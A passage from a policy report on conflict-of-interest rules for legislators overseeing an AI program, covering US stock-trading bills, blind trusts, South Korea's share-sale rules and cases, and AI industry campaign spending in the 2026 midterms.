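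Another House bill, H.R. 1908, contains a fairly simple remedy. It exempts a small business only if it poses no conflict of interest. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a conflict, but that should be easy for a startup bidding to supply a program that the member oversees.

A forced sale also creates a temporary risk. Under H.R. 5106, an overseer would have up to 180 days to sell and could attend closed briefings throughout. A member who learned in the third month that the program was about to cut its chip order could sell that afternoon. This would still be insider trading, but the member could claim to have sold because the law required it, which a prosecutor would find hard to disprove. A fixed schedule, such as selling a sixth of the shares on the first day of each month, would prevent members from choosing when to sell.

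### How a blind trust works

Several other bills would let members put their shares in a qualified blind trust instead of selling them, and H.R. 396 would require it. The chamber's ethics committee must first approve the trust and its trustee. After the transfer, the trustee manages the assets alone. Each quarter, the member may learn the trust's total value and income, but not what it holds.

The member still knows what went into the trust, though. If the household put its $300,000 of Nvidia shares into a trust in January, the member would still know about them when voting on a chip order in March. The law requires the trustee to notify the owner when an original asset is gone or worth less than $1,000. Until that notice arrives, the member can be sure that the trust still holds some Nvidia shares, and will probably assume that it holds most of them. The bias comes from what the member believes,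 so it would be just as strong if the trustee had already sold 90 percent of the shares without the member knowing.

The trust works much better after the notice, because the trustee might buy AMD, or even buy Nvidia again, without the member knowing. But the ordinary rules don't require the trustee to sell the original shares quickly, and a trustee who likes Nvidia might keep them for years. The owner can order the sale of an original asset if new duties make it a conflict, so a member who joined an AI committee could have the Nvidia shares sold. Congress could also set a deadline. H.R. 3849, a bill on digital assets such as cryptocurrency, would require the sale of everything in the trust within six months.

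A trust is poorly suited to holding the startup stake. Assets placed in one must generally be free of restrictions on their sale, unless the ethics committee approves an exception, and shares in private companies usually have such restrictions. Trusts also cost money to set up and run, and the Congressional Research Service lists how officials would pay for them as a question Congress might consider. For a household that would be content with an index fund, selling the shares is simpler and gives the public more certainty.

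H.R. 7008 has a much looser exemption. It covers investments in any trust over which the member's family has no authority, even if the family knows what the trust holds. If the spouse's parents set up a trust with an aunt as trustee, the aunt could buy Nvidia shares for it and tell the couple about them.

### Should members have to give up what they own?

The House Ethics Manual discusses the breadth of members' votes and their ties to constituents, and also argues that members should not "be expected to fully strip themselves of worldly goods".

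Members would have to give up shares in particular companies, but they could keep all their wealth invested through a broad index fund. Because members vote on every industry, it seems better for them to own a little of everything than a lot of one company. They would still lose money in a recession, as would constituents with retirement savings, but they would have little reason to prefer Nvidia to AMD. The small-business exemptions would let many farmers and owners of local businesses keep the assets that tie them most closely to their constituents.

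### Tax and recruitment

Selling can trigger a large tax bill. If the household paid $60,000 for its $300,000 of Nvidia shares, selling them would produce a gain of $240,000. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent on long-term gains, it would owe $57,120, about a third of a member's salary. Republican leaders were hesitant about a full ban partly because it could cost members money, according to a Raw Story source who was at a closed meeting.

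Most owners would have to pay this tax eventually, so they mainly lose the ability to delay it. Deferring a $57,120 bill for ten years is worth about $22,000 at 5 percent interest. The loss is larger for someone who planned to hold the shares until death, because the heirs would have owed no income tax on the gain. Executive-branch officials who must sell can get a certificate that lets them defer the tax if they reinvest in diversified funds or Treasury securities, but members of Congress can't. Extending these certificates to members would solve most of the problem, though it would give them a tax break that their constituents don't get.

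The proposed bans seem unlikely to deter most good candidates who own stocks. Studies of members' portfolios show that, on average, they match the market at best, so an index fund would have served many members just as well. The bans would be harder on people such as a founder whose wealth is nearly all in one company. Congress would probably lose a few such candidates, including some with technical knowledge that an AI committee needs.

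Nearly 60 incoming members have signed a pledge to ban congressional stock trading, according to Murray. This shows that plenty of people who support a ban will run for Congress, but not how many wealthier candidates a ban would deter, since anyone deterred would not be among the newly elected.

### Spouses' careers

All five bills cover spouses, because a ban that left them out would be almost useless. A member could put Nvidia shares in a husband's or wife's name. But spouses did not run for office, and a strict ban could end the career of one who manages investments for a living, so the four general bills make exceptions for spouses' work.

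Some of these exceptions are generous. S. 1498 lets a spouse keep shares received as pay for sitting on a company's board. An overseer's husband could join a chipmaker's board and receive its shares every year while she helped decide how many chips the government bought from it. It would be reasonable to let him keep the job but have her leave the committee.

None of the five bills covers adult children, so a member could give shares to a 25-year-old daughter. S. 2143, a separate bill on digital assets, covers parents, siblings and adult children. That may be too broad a rule for every member of Congress, since a legislator cannot make a brother sell his investments and may not know what they are.

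### Advance notice of sales

Under H.R. 7008, a member who wants to sell stock must publish a notice 7 to 14 days beforehand. Other investors might see the notice, assume the member has inside information and sell first. The price would then fall before the member could sell, which seems unfair to a member who is selling only to pay for something like a new roof.

Most notices of planned sales would probably have little effect. Members made nearly 36,000 trades in the past three years, according to advocacy groups cited by Murray. If half were sales, traders would see about 16 notices a day, nearly all of them uninformative. A notice from a committee chair would get much more attention, which is partly the point of the rule, because an informed sale is less profitable if everyone else hears about it a week earlier.

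Richard Burr, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold $1.6 million of shares on February 13, 2020, before the market crashed. If he had been required to give seven days' notice and had filed it that day, he could have sold on February 20, when the S&P 500 closed at almost the same level, and still avoided the crash. But the public would have learned that he was selling nearly all his stocks before the crash began.

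Members might also be able to get around the rule. If they didn't have to complete the sales they announced, they could file a new notice every week and always be free to sell. Investors would soon learn to ignore these notices. Congress could prevent this by requiring members to complete any sale they announce, or by limiting how many notices they can file each year.

A legislator who oversees a secret program could leak information about it by announcing a stock sale. If three members of an AI committee announced in the same week that they were selling chip shares, foreign intelligence services would notice as quickly as traders. Requiring members to sell before their first briefing would avoid this.

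### Constitutional doubts

The Constitution sets the qualifications for members of Congress, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969) that the House cannot refuse to seat an elected member who meets them. A law that barred anyone with Nvidia shares from Congress would therefore probably be unconstitutional. The five bills would instead regulate what members do in office and fine those who disobey, and the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules and punish its members.

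The objection that a forced sale takes private property is weak for the Nvidia shares, because the government does not take them and the household can sell them at the market price on any trading day. The objection would be stronger for shares in a private startup if a short deadline forced the spouse to accept whatever the only interested buyer offered. This is another reason to give owners of private shares more time, as H.R. 1908 does by allowing up to five years for complex investments.

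The December revision raises harder questions because it also applies to the other two branches. The president and the justices already file financial disclosures, but restricting what they buy goes further. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2011 that the Court had never decided whether Congress could impose even the disclosure requirements on it. Enforcement is also awkward, because the House and Senate ethics committees can fine members of Congress but not a president or a justice. If a justice challenged the law, eight colleagues under the same restrictions might have to rule on it.

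These doubts matter less for legislators. If a court struck down the parts that apply to presidents and justices, it could probably leave the rules for Congress in force, especially if the law stated that each part should stand separately.

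## How do bans tied to the industry an official oversees work?

The general bans before Congress would cover shares in almost every company. A narrower rule restricts only the shares that an official's work could affect, so a member overseeing an AI program might have to sell Nvidia shares but could keep Coca-Cola shares. US law already applies rules like this to the officials who would run such a program and to some of the aides who would help supervise it. South Korea applies one to legislators themselves.

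### The criminal law for executive-branch officials

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive-branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer count as the official's own. Taking part includes giving advice, running an investigation or signing a contract. A prosecutor must show that the official knew about the interest, but not that it changed the decision or that the official made any money. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the breach was willful.

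A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on an identifiable group of them. A contract with Nvidia would count, and so would a regulation for chipmakers, but a decision about how much the country spends on science probably would not.

The statute lets officials keep their shares if they stay out of matters where those shares create a conflict, but this is often impractical. For example, an Energy Department official who bought chips for the Genesis Mission and owned Nvidia shares would have to stay out of almost all of their own work.

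Federal ethics regulations exempt small holdings. An official may work on a contract if the official's household owns no more than $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies that are parties to it. For a general rule that affects a whole industry, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all the affected companies together. An official may also hold up to $50,000 in funds concentrated in the affected industry, and any amount in diversified funds. An official with $14,000 of Nvidia shares could therefore negotiate with the company but have to step aside the next day if an 8 percent price rise brought the holding to $15,120. Shares in private companies are not exempt, so even a small stake in an AI startup would disqualify an official from handling its contract.

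### The waivers for David Sacks

The person who appoints an official can waive the law in writing. The official must first disclose the interest, and the appointer must find it "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, received two such waivers, one for cryptocurrency policy and one for AI. The cryptocurrency waiver stated that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which was his own. The waivers said that he had sold or was selling most of the assets that could cause a conflict, and that the rest were not substantial enough to matter. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the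 story, and his spokesperson said he had followed the ethics rules.

Whether an interest is substantial depends partly on how rich the official is, because the regulations suggest comparing the holding with the official's total assets. For an official with $300 million in assets, a $3 million stake is only 1 percent. This comparison makes some sense, since a rich person may care less about a given sum, but $3 million is still far more than the $40,000 that seemed worrying for an ordinary legislator.

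The White House also had a reason to grant waivers freely, because it wanted Sacks's help and its own lawyers decided whether he could give it. If Congress copied this arrangement for a small AI committee, someone other than party leaders should grant the waivers.

### Lists and trading rules at two agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, publishes a list of companies whose securities its commissioners and many of its employees may not own. The ban also applies to their spouses and minor children. The list covers companies that operate, build or fuel reactors, and their parent companies. It also covers energy and utility funds with more than 25 percent of their assets in such companies.

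A list like this is easy to follow because an employee only has to look up a name, and nobody has to decide whether a particular meeting affects a particular company. The fund limit also addresses a gap in several of the proposed congressional bans. A semiconductor fund with 21 percent of its assets in Nvidia would be under the 25 percent limit if Nvidia were the only listed company it held, but it would almost certainly exceed the limit if AMD and TSMC were also listed. However, someone has to keep the list current, which is harder for AI suppliers than for reactor operators.

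The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, adopted stricter trading rules in February 2022, after disclosures showed that two of its regional bank presidents had traded actively in 2020 while it was rescuing financial markets. Its senior officials may no longer buy individual shares or sector funds. For other investments, they must get advance approval, give 45 days' notice that they cannot withdraw, and hold each purchase for at least a year. The ban on buying shares covers every industry because interest rates affect them all.

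A 45-day notice rule would work better than the seven-day rule in H.R. 7008. With seven days' notice, Richard Burr could still have avoided the crash of 2020. With 45 days' notice, he could not have sold until March 30, when the S&P 500 was about 22 percent below its level on the day he actually sold.

Burr's stock sales early in the pandemic also show the limits of a ban tied to one industry. He chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and a ban on shares in intelligence contractors would have left him free to sell nearly everything else. This weakness matters less for legislators who oversee an AI program, because the program would usually affect fewer companies than a pandemic does.

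### Senate aides and the Armed Services Committee

A Senate rule requires some committee aides to sell shares that their committee's work could affect. It applies only to aides who work more than 90 days a year, and it covers "substantial holdings" without defining "substantial." The Senate's ethics committee can let an aide keep the shares after consulting the aide's supervisor, or the aide can agree with the ethics committee and the supervisor to stay out of their own committee's work where there is a conflict.

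The Senate Armed Services Committee bars its staff, their spouses and their dependent children from owning shares in defense contractors. It has also long expected nominees for senior Pentagon jobs to sell such shares before confirmation. Neither requirement applies to the committee's senators, who can therefore make a nominee sell shares in a company and then vote on that company's contracts while owning shares in it themselves.

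A senator on the committee does far more work on defense than on most other subjects, and has more power over it than any aide. This weakens the usual argument for letting senators keep their shares, which is that they vote on everything. The committee evidently considers it practical to define a defense contractor and to make people sell their shares. The remaining objection is that senators, unlike aides, are elected. That is a weak reason to let them keep the shares, though it is a reason not to bar them from office.

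### South Korea's rule

South Korea's Public Service Ethics Act requires members of the National Assembly, and everyone else who must publish their assets, to sell shares. The Ministry of Personnel Management's *Blind Stock Trusts* sets the threshold at 30 million won (roughly $20,000) of shares, counting those owned by the official's spouse, parents and children. A legislator who owns 20 million won of shares in Samsung Electronics would therefore exceed the threshold if her mother owned 15 million won in Naver, a Korean internet company that develops AI.

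The legislator then has two months to sell the shares, put them in a blind trust, or ask a review committee to rule that they have no connection with her duties. If the committee finds no connection, the family may keep the shares. Otherwise, she must sell them or put them in a blind trust.

The Assembly strengthened this procedure in 2020. Jeon, in *Preventing Stock Conflicts of Interest for Senior Officials*, reported that the amendment passed by 243 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. It doubled the deadline for requesting a review from one month to two, but barred officials from work related to their shares during the review or if they missed the deadline. Reviews typically took one to two months, according to Son, in *'Preventing the Second Yoon Je and Kim Jowon'*, and officials had previously been free to do that work while they waited. The maximum fine for ignoring the bar rose from 10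 million to 20 million won. As Jeon describes the amendment, a legislator who has not yet requested a review can apparently keep doing related work until the two months end.

A blind trust holds the shares only temporarily. If the trustee has not sold them within six months, an ethics committee recommends moving the official to another position. The official therefore cannot assume for years that the trust still holds the original shares, as a US legislator might.

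The process starts again after certain events, such as a price rise that takes the family's shares above 30 million won or a change of job. The ministry gives a legislator's move to a new committee as an example of a job change. A member of a culture committee might be able to keep shares in a chipmaker but have to sell them after joining a science committee.

A review triggered by a change of committee would help with new members of an AI committee, but not when a committee takes up a new subject. Senator Katie Britt, for example, would not have faced a new review when the Banking Committee questioned the head of Nvidia, because she had not changed committees.

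The rule covers private companies, but their shares can be valued very low. If a company has operated for less than four years and nobody has recently sold enough of its shares to set a price, the ministry values the shares by the company's net assets per share. A legislator's husband might own 10 percent of an AI startup with net assets of 200 million won. His stake would count as 20 million won and fall below the threshold, even if investors would pay a billion won for it because the startup was likely to win a government contract.

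### How close must the connection be?

Chon Ha-ram, who leads a small opposition party in the Assembly, sued after the reviewers ruled that all of his wife's shares were related to his duties. She owned shares in about ten companies, including Samsung Electronics, Naver and the internet company Kakao, along with 10,000 shares in Yanolja, an unlisted company. Chon sat on the committee that handles economic policy, and he argued that membership of one committee could not connect him to every company his wife had invested in.

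Representative Chon Ha-ram lost his lawsuit against a blind trust order in early 2026, according to 비즈한국's *Reform Party Representative Chon Ha-ram Loses Lawsuit Challenging 'Blind Trust' Order*. The Seoul Administrative Court reasoned that his work gave him high-level information about the whole economy and considerable influence over share prices. It ruled that reviewers did not have to find a specific link between his duties and each company. If they did, the court said, the most powerful officials might escape the rule because their powers were so broad.

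The US House instead treats the breadth of members' work as a reason not to make them sell. The Korean court's reasoning seems better for officials who regularly see confidential economic information, since they can profit from more companies. But it can turn a rule about one industry into nearly a general ban. Chon, who had said he wanted a legal judgment, sold all the shares before the court ruled.

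The court also said the law should prevent conflicts, not just recover unfair profits afterward. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an official traded on inside information or on something learned privately, so the court believed the trading itself damages public trust.

### The missing foreign shares

The Asia Business Daily's *Overseas Stocks Held by High-Ranking Officials Should Undergo Job-Related Conflict Review* reported in April 2025 that South Korea's conflict-of-interest rule for shareholdings applied only to domestic shares. A legislator who had to sell Samsung shares could apparently use the money to buy Nvidia shares. Park Jie-won, a Democratic Party legislator, had introduced a bill to include foreign shares and to publish review results where privacy allowed.

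The gap is large for AI. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and Korean companies. A legislator could help decide how many of those chips the government bought while owning any amount of Nvidia stock.

The rule may push officials toward foreign technology companies. Oh Se-hoon, then the mayor of Seoul, said he had concentrated on US shares because the ethics law made Korean ones difficult to trade, according to 비즈한국's *Investing Like Oh Se-hoon?*. His household's shares rose in value from 400 million won to 2.9 billion won in a year, and he and his wife both owned Nvidia. Many Koreans without public jobs were also buying US technology shares, so the law may explain only part of his choice.

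The gap still existed in January 2026. The head of South Korea's financial regulator had sold all his listed domestic shares after taking office, to avoid conflicts of interest, but kept about 160 million won of foreign shares, according to The Asia Business Daily's *94 Billion Won in Tesla Stocks*. There is no sign that Park's bill has passed since.

The government did close a smaller gap in June 2026. Korean exchanges had begun to list funds that follow a single company's share price, in some cases doubling its daily moves. 성 (2026) reported in *고위공직자도 '단일종목 ETF' 규제…3천만원 넘으면 매각·백지신탁* that reviewers had decided to treat these funds like ordinary shares. An official with 40 million won in a fund tracking Samsung may now have to sell it, while one with 400 million won in Nvidia shares apparently does not. If Congress wrote a similar rule that covered only American companies, the rule would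 miss TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory for them.

It is also hard for the public to tell whether officials obey the rule. 김 (2026), in *청와대 참모 4명 주식 38억…매각·백지신탁 '무답'*, examined the asset reports of six presidential aides appointed since June. Four had household shares above the threshold, worth 3.83 billion won in total. The aides may all have complied, but the reports showed what they owned on the day they were appointed, not whether they had since sold it, and the president's office did not answer when asked.

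### The Lee Choon-suak case

On August 4, 2025, press photographers in the National Assembly caught Lee Choon-suak, a veteran legislator, trading shares in Naver and LG CNS, an information-technology company, on a phone. The account belonged to an aide named Cha. Lee then led the division of a government policy-planning committee that covered AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Borrowed-Name Trading Allegations' Lee Choonseok Questioned for 7 Hours*.

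On the same day, the science ministry announced the teams it had chosen for a state-backed project to build national AI models. Naver's cloud business led one team, and LG CNS belonged to another. Anyone who knew the choices beforehand could have bought shares in Naver or LG CNS before other investors heard the news.

Lee first said he had taken the aide's phone into the chamber by mistake. The police set up a team of 25 investigators, including legal and financial specialists, and searched his office and home within a week of the photographs. They questioned him for more than seven hours.

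The police finished their investigation in December and found that Lee had invested about 1.2 billion won (roughly $800,000) over several years, although his declared wealth was only about 400 million won. Lee said the money came from a book event and from gifts at family occasions. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Refer Lawmaker Lee Chunseok to Prosecution for Alleged Stock Transactions* reported that more than 90 percent of the investments had lost money. The police found no evidence that he had used undisclosed information, and his trading did not look like typical insider trading. They sent the case to prosecutors over the borrowed account, his failure to sell the shares or put them in a blind trust, and the gifts.

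Prosecutors asked the police to investigate the insider-trading allegation again. They eventually accepted the police's conclusion and indicted Lee on the other charges on September 8, 2026, according to Financial News' *Prosecutors indict independent lawmaker Lee Chun-seok without detention* (2026). The indictment alleges that he received a phone with a trading app and its password from the aide around March 2020 and again around June 2024, shortly after he returned to the Assembly. It also alleges that the account came to hold more than 30 million won of shares, which he did not sell or put in a blind trust in time. He is also accused of accepting about 29 million won from four acquaintances around 2021, when he was the Assembly's secretary general.

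Prosecutors also charged the aide, a secretary and the four acquaintances. They allege that after the photographs appeared, the aide told the secretary to shred documents from Lee's office and remove a laptop. The documents reportedly had no direct connection with the insider-trading allegation. Their destruction still makes it a little harder to be confident that investigators saw everything.

Lee denied most of the charges at the first hearing, on November 11. *“오롯이 제 잘못” ‘주식 차명거래’ 이춘석 의원 첫 공판서 주요 혐의 부인* (전, 2026) reported that his lawyers admitted he had borrowed the account but denied that he did so to avoid declaring his assets. They also argued that he had no duty to sell the shares, because the companies had nothing to do with his work. They said 20 million won of the alleged gifts was payment for legal advice, although the man who gave Lee that money admitted the charge he himself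 faced. Lee told the court that he alone was responsible. The court had not reached a verdict by December 5, and the next hearing is on December 23.

윤 (2026), in *무료함 달래려 소액 주식 거래”…‘차명 거래’ 이춘석, 혐의 대부분 부인*, reported that Lee's lawyers also said he began making small trades to relieve his boredom after he lost his party's primary in April 2020. This might explain how he started, but not why he was still using an aide's account in 2025, when he had a seat in the Assembly and a role in AI policy.

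### Proving the holding and proving the secret

Prosecutors could bring a case against Lee over shares he held, even though they found no evidence that he had traded on a secret. The two offenses require different proof:

| Question for the court | Failing to sell or entrust shares | Insider trading |
|---|---|---|
| Did the official control the shares? | Must be proved | Must be proved |
| Was the holding above the threshold when the deadline passed? | Must be proved | Irrelevant |
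| Were the shares related to official duties? | Disputed in Lee's case | Irrelevant |
| Did the official know something important that the public did not? | Irrelevant | Must be proved |
| Did the official use that knowledge to trade? | Irrelevant | Must be proved |

Investigators can establish value and dates from account records, and Lee has admitted using the account. They do not need to find out what he heard in a planning meeting or what he was thinking when he bought Naver. Not needing that evidence would matter even more in the United States because of the Speech or Debate Clause.

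A ban on holding shares also applies to people who lose money or have no inside information. Lee's losses weaken the case that he traded on secrets, and he may never have done so. But a legislator who owned Naver shares while helping to shape AI policy would have had a conflict of interest even if the shares lost money. Violations of such a ban are easier to prove, but the law will sometimes punish people who never misused information.

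Detection worked less well in this case. South Korea's rule relies on officials to report what they own, and shares in an aide's name do not appear in a legislator's report. Prosecutors date the borrowed account to 2020, but police began investigating only after the photographs appeared five years later. Rules that require officials to sell shares need a way to find hidden accounts, such as checks of brokerage records, and severe penalties for using them.

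Lee's defense also shows a weakness in how the rule defines a conflict. He can dispute whether Naver was related to his duties because the answer depends on what those duties were and how broadly the court reads them. The ruling against Chon supports a broad reading, but it concerned a different committee role and does not settle Lee's case. A published list like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would leave much less to dispute, because a court would only have to check whether Naver was on it.

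## What do campaign money and later jobs from AI and defense companies do?

A legislator who sells every share in a program's suppliers can still take campaign money from the people who run those companies, and can later take a job there. Campaign money helps donors get meetings, and companies direct it to the legislators who oversee them. Researchers have had much more trouble showing that it changes votes. A later job can be worth far more to a legislator personally than campaign money, and the rules on such jobs mainly restrict lobbying Congress.

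### Legal ways to give

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for Congress. A company can instead set up a political action committee, or PAC, which collects voluntary gifts from its managers and shareholders and passes them on to candidates. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, calls this kind of PAC a separate segregated fund.

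An established company PAC can give a candidate $5,000 per election, and an individual can give $3,500, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*. Primaries and general elections count separately, so a chipmaker's PAC and twenty of its executives could together give up to $150,000 to the campaign of a legislator who oversees AI programs.

Super PACs and politically active nonprofit groups can take much larger sums:

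| Channel | Who may pay | Limit | Does the public learn who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company PAC | Mainly managers and shareholders | $5,000 per election to a candidate | Yes, for all but small gifts |
| Personal gift | Any citizen, including an executive | $3,500 per election to a candidate | Yes, for all but small gifts |
| Super PAC | People, companies and unions, but not federal contractors | None | Yes, though the named donor may be a nonprofit |
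| Nonprofit group | Almost anyone | None | Usually not |

Some donors use several kinds of political groups at once. Leading the Future, the largest AI political spending network, consists of three super PACs and Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on technology companies' political spending.

### The ban on contributions by federal contractors

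A company that sells to the federal government may not give to candidates, parties or super PACs, or pay for its own election ads. The FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024) explains that the ban starts when an agency asks for proposals or negotiations begin, whichever comes first. It ends when the company finishes the work or the negotiations fail. A cloud company bidding for an AGI contract would therefore have to stop giving before it won the contract.

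A contractor's executives, employees and shareholders may still give their own money. If OpenAI sold models to the program, it could not donate to Leading the Future, but its president could still give $25 million. The contractor can also keep running a company PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line*.

The ban applies only to companies that contract directly with the government and are paid with money Congress appropriated, so some suppliers would escape it. A chipmaker that sells to a server company, which then sells servers to the program, can apparently still make political contributions. So can a company that donates computing credits, as several Genesis Mission partners have, unless it also has a paid federal contract. Corporate structure can also exempt a contribution. After Chevron gave $2.5 million to a super PAC in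 2012, the FEC dismissed a complaint because a separate Chevron subsidiary held the federal contracts.

The ban also does not cover state elections. Meta has funded super PACs that try to shape AI policy in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

The ban on campaign contributions by federal contractors is weakly enforced. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, says the FEC does not search campaign reports for illegal contributions by contractors, so watchdog groups have to find them and file complaints. The FEC first punished a contractor for giving to a super PAC in 2017, when it fined a construction company $34,000 for a $200,000 contribution, the Washington Examiner reported in *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*. Enforcement later stalled because the commission had too few members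 to act.

The main court test of the ban on campaign contributions by federal contractors is *Wagner v. FEC* (2015). Three people with federal contracts argued that the ban violated their freedom of speech. Two had finished their contracts by the time the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, which left only Jan Miller, who wanted to give to candidates and parties. The court unanimously upheld the ban.

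The judges asked whether the ban served an important purpose and was "closely drawn" to it, which is a demanding test but not the strictest one. According to the FEC's account of the case, the court accepted two purposes for the ban, preventing people from trading money for contracts and ensuring that contracts were awarded on merit. The judges noted that Miller could take part in politics in other ways and that the ban would end when the contract did. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in January 2016.

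According to a summary published by JD Supra, the ruling did not cover companies, gifts to super PACs or a contractor's own election ads. A company that wanted to fund a super PAC could still argue that money spent independently of candidates does not corrupt them.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which relied on White's tracker. The figure is consistent with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million, $170 million of it from crypto. Super PACs must report large purchases of election ads within a day or two, so later filings should not change the total much.

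PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts about $4 billion in spending by outside groups on primaries and decided general-election races. AI money was only about 2 percent of that, but it was concentrated in a few races and came to more than $20 million in one House primary.

Two rival networks dominated the spending. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told staff in the fall that he had no plans to give a second $25 million.

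Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, though the gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

The networks competed most directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The table shows the AI money in that race and four others.

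| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
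| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |

The New York and South Carolina figures come from Stan, and the others come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The counts differ a little. Sledge puts spending on Bores at $21.3 million, and White puts AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million.

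Donors and networks announce totals much larger than the spending on races. Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). White's tracker showed that the network's three super PACs had raised $75.8 million that summer. The claimed total may include pledges and money held by the nonprofit. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry super PACs and nonprofits. Some of that money was still unspent after the election, including just over $20 million at Leading the Future.

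Many of the AI networks' candidates lost, but Republicans generally did very badly that year. Only 3 percent of the $345 million that SLF PAC, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent in decided races supported winners, compared with all of the $282 million from its Democratic counterpart. So the results are poor evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, though the nickname "Data Center Darline" probably hurt Graham.

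Donors may also have goals that election results don't measure. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where the money could hardly affect who won. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards friendly legislators and improves the network's record. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online ad campaigns. The networks praised one Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and one Republican as a "MAGA warrior," which helps the candidates but gives voters no information about AI policy.

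A super PAC can also influence legislators it never helps, because they fear becoming its next target. The crypto industry tried this most openly. It spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate, but he won. It also spent $1.9 million supporting Bryan Steil, the sponsor of the House's stock-trading bill, but he lost his seat. These losses should make legislators less afraid of such spending, at least for a while.

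### Defense companies and their committees

For decades, defense companies have given more quietly and in smaller sums to the legislators who handle their business. The watchdog group Public Citizen calculated in July 2022 that the industry had given about $10 million during that election cycle to members of the House and Senate armed services committees, an average of roughly $120,000 for each of about 85 members. The industry also gives heavily to the members who set the military's budget in detail. OpenSecrets, which compiles election filings, has in recent cycles ranked Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, among the largest House recipients of defense money.

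Public Citizen compared the $10 million in donations with a $45 billion increase in the proposed defense budget and called it a return of nearly 450,000 percent. That figure is right only if the donations caused the whole increase, but Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, inflation was high, and many committee members had sought their seats because their districts depend on bases or shipyards. The comparison does show how cheap it would be to give to every overseer, since $150,000 each is a trivial expense for a company that hopes to sell a billion dollars of chips to an AGI project.

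### Does money get donors a meeting?

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment that provides the best evidence on access. In 2013 a liberal group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its local members and the legislator to discuss a bill. Everyone due to attend was a campaign donor, but the group mentioned this only to randomly chosen offices. Eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5 percent) made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 percent).

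The offices were chosen at random, so donors living in friendlier districts or asking more politely for meetings probably don't explain the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on eleven meetings. Most offices offered meetings only with more junior staff, even when they knew about the donations. The experiment measured only access, so a legislator may have listened to donors without acting on their requests.

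Companies behave as if access to certain committees is worth paying for. In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) collected more than 440,000 observations of candidates and committees in 99 state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2014. They compared changes in donations to legislators who gained a position with changes for legislators who didn't. Interest groups gave more to legislators who joined the committees that regulated them. The groups also gave considerable sums to legislators who gained power over procedure, such as chairs who can decide whether a bill gets a hearing.

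Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, studied members of Congress who lost committee seats against their will. When a party loses many seats in an election, it also gets fewer places on committees, and its most junior committee members have to leave. Their opinions and home districts stay much the same, but industries that the committee oversaw cut their contributions to these members and gave more to the new committee members from the other party. Donors with partisan aims gave the displaced members more, presumably to help them win reelection.

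This is strong evidence that businesses give much of their money based on a legislator's committee seat rather than on who the legislator is. A legislator who joined an AGI oversight committee could therefore expect more money from AGI suppliers, even without having shown any interest in AI before. A member with a conflict of interest might also be reluctant to give up the seat for fear of losing that money.

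### Does it change what legislators do?

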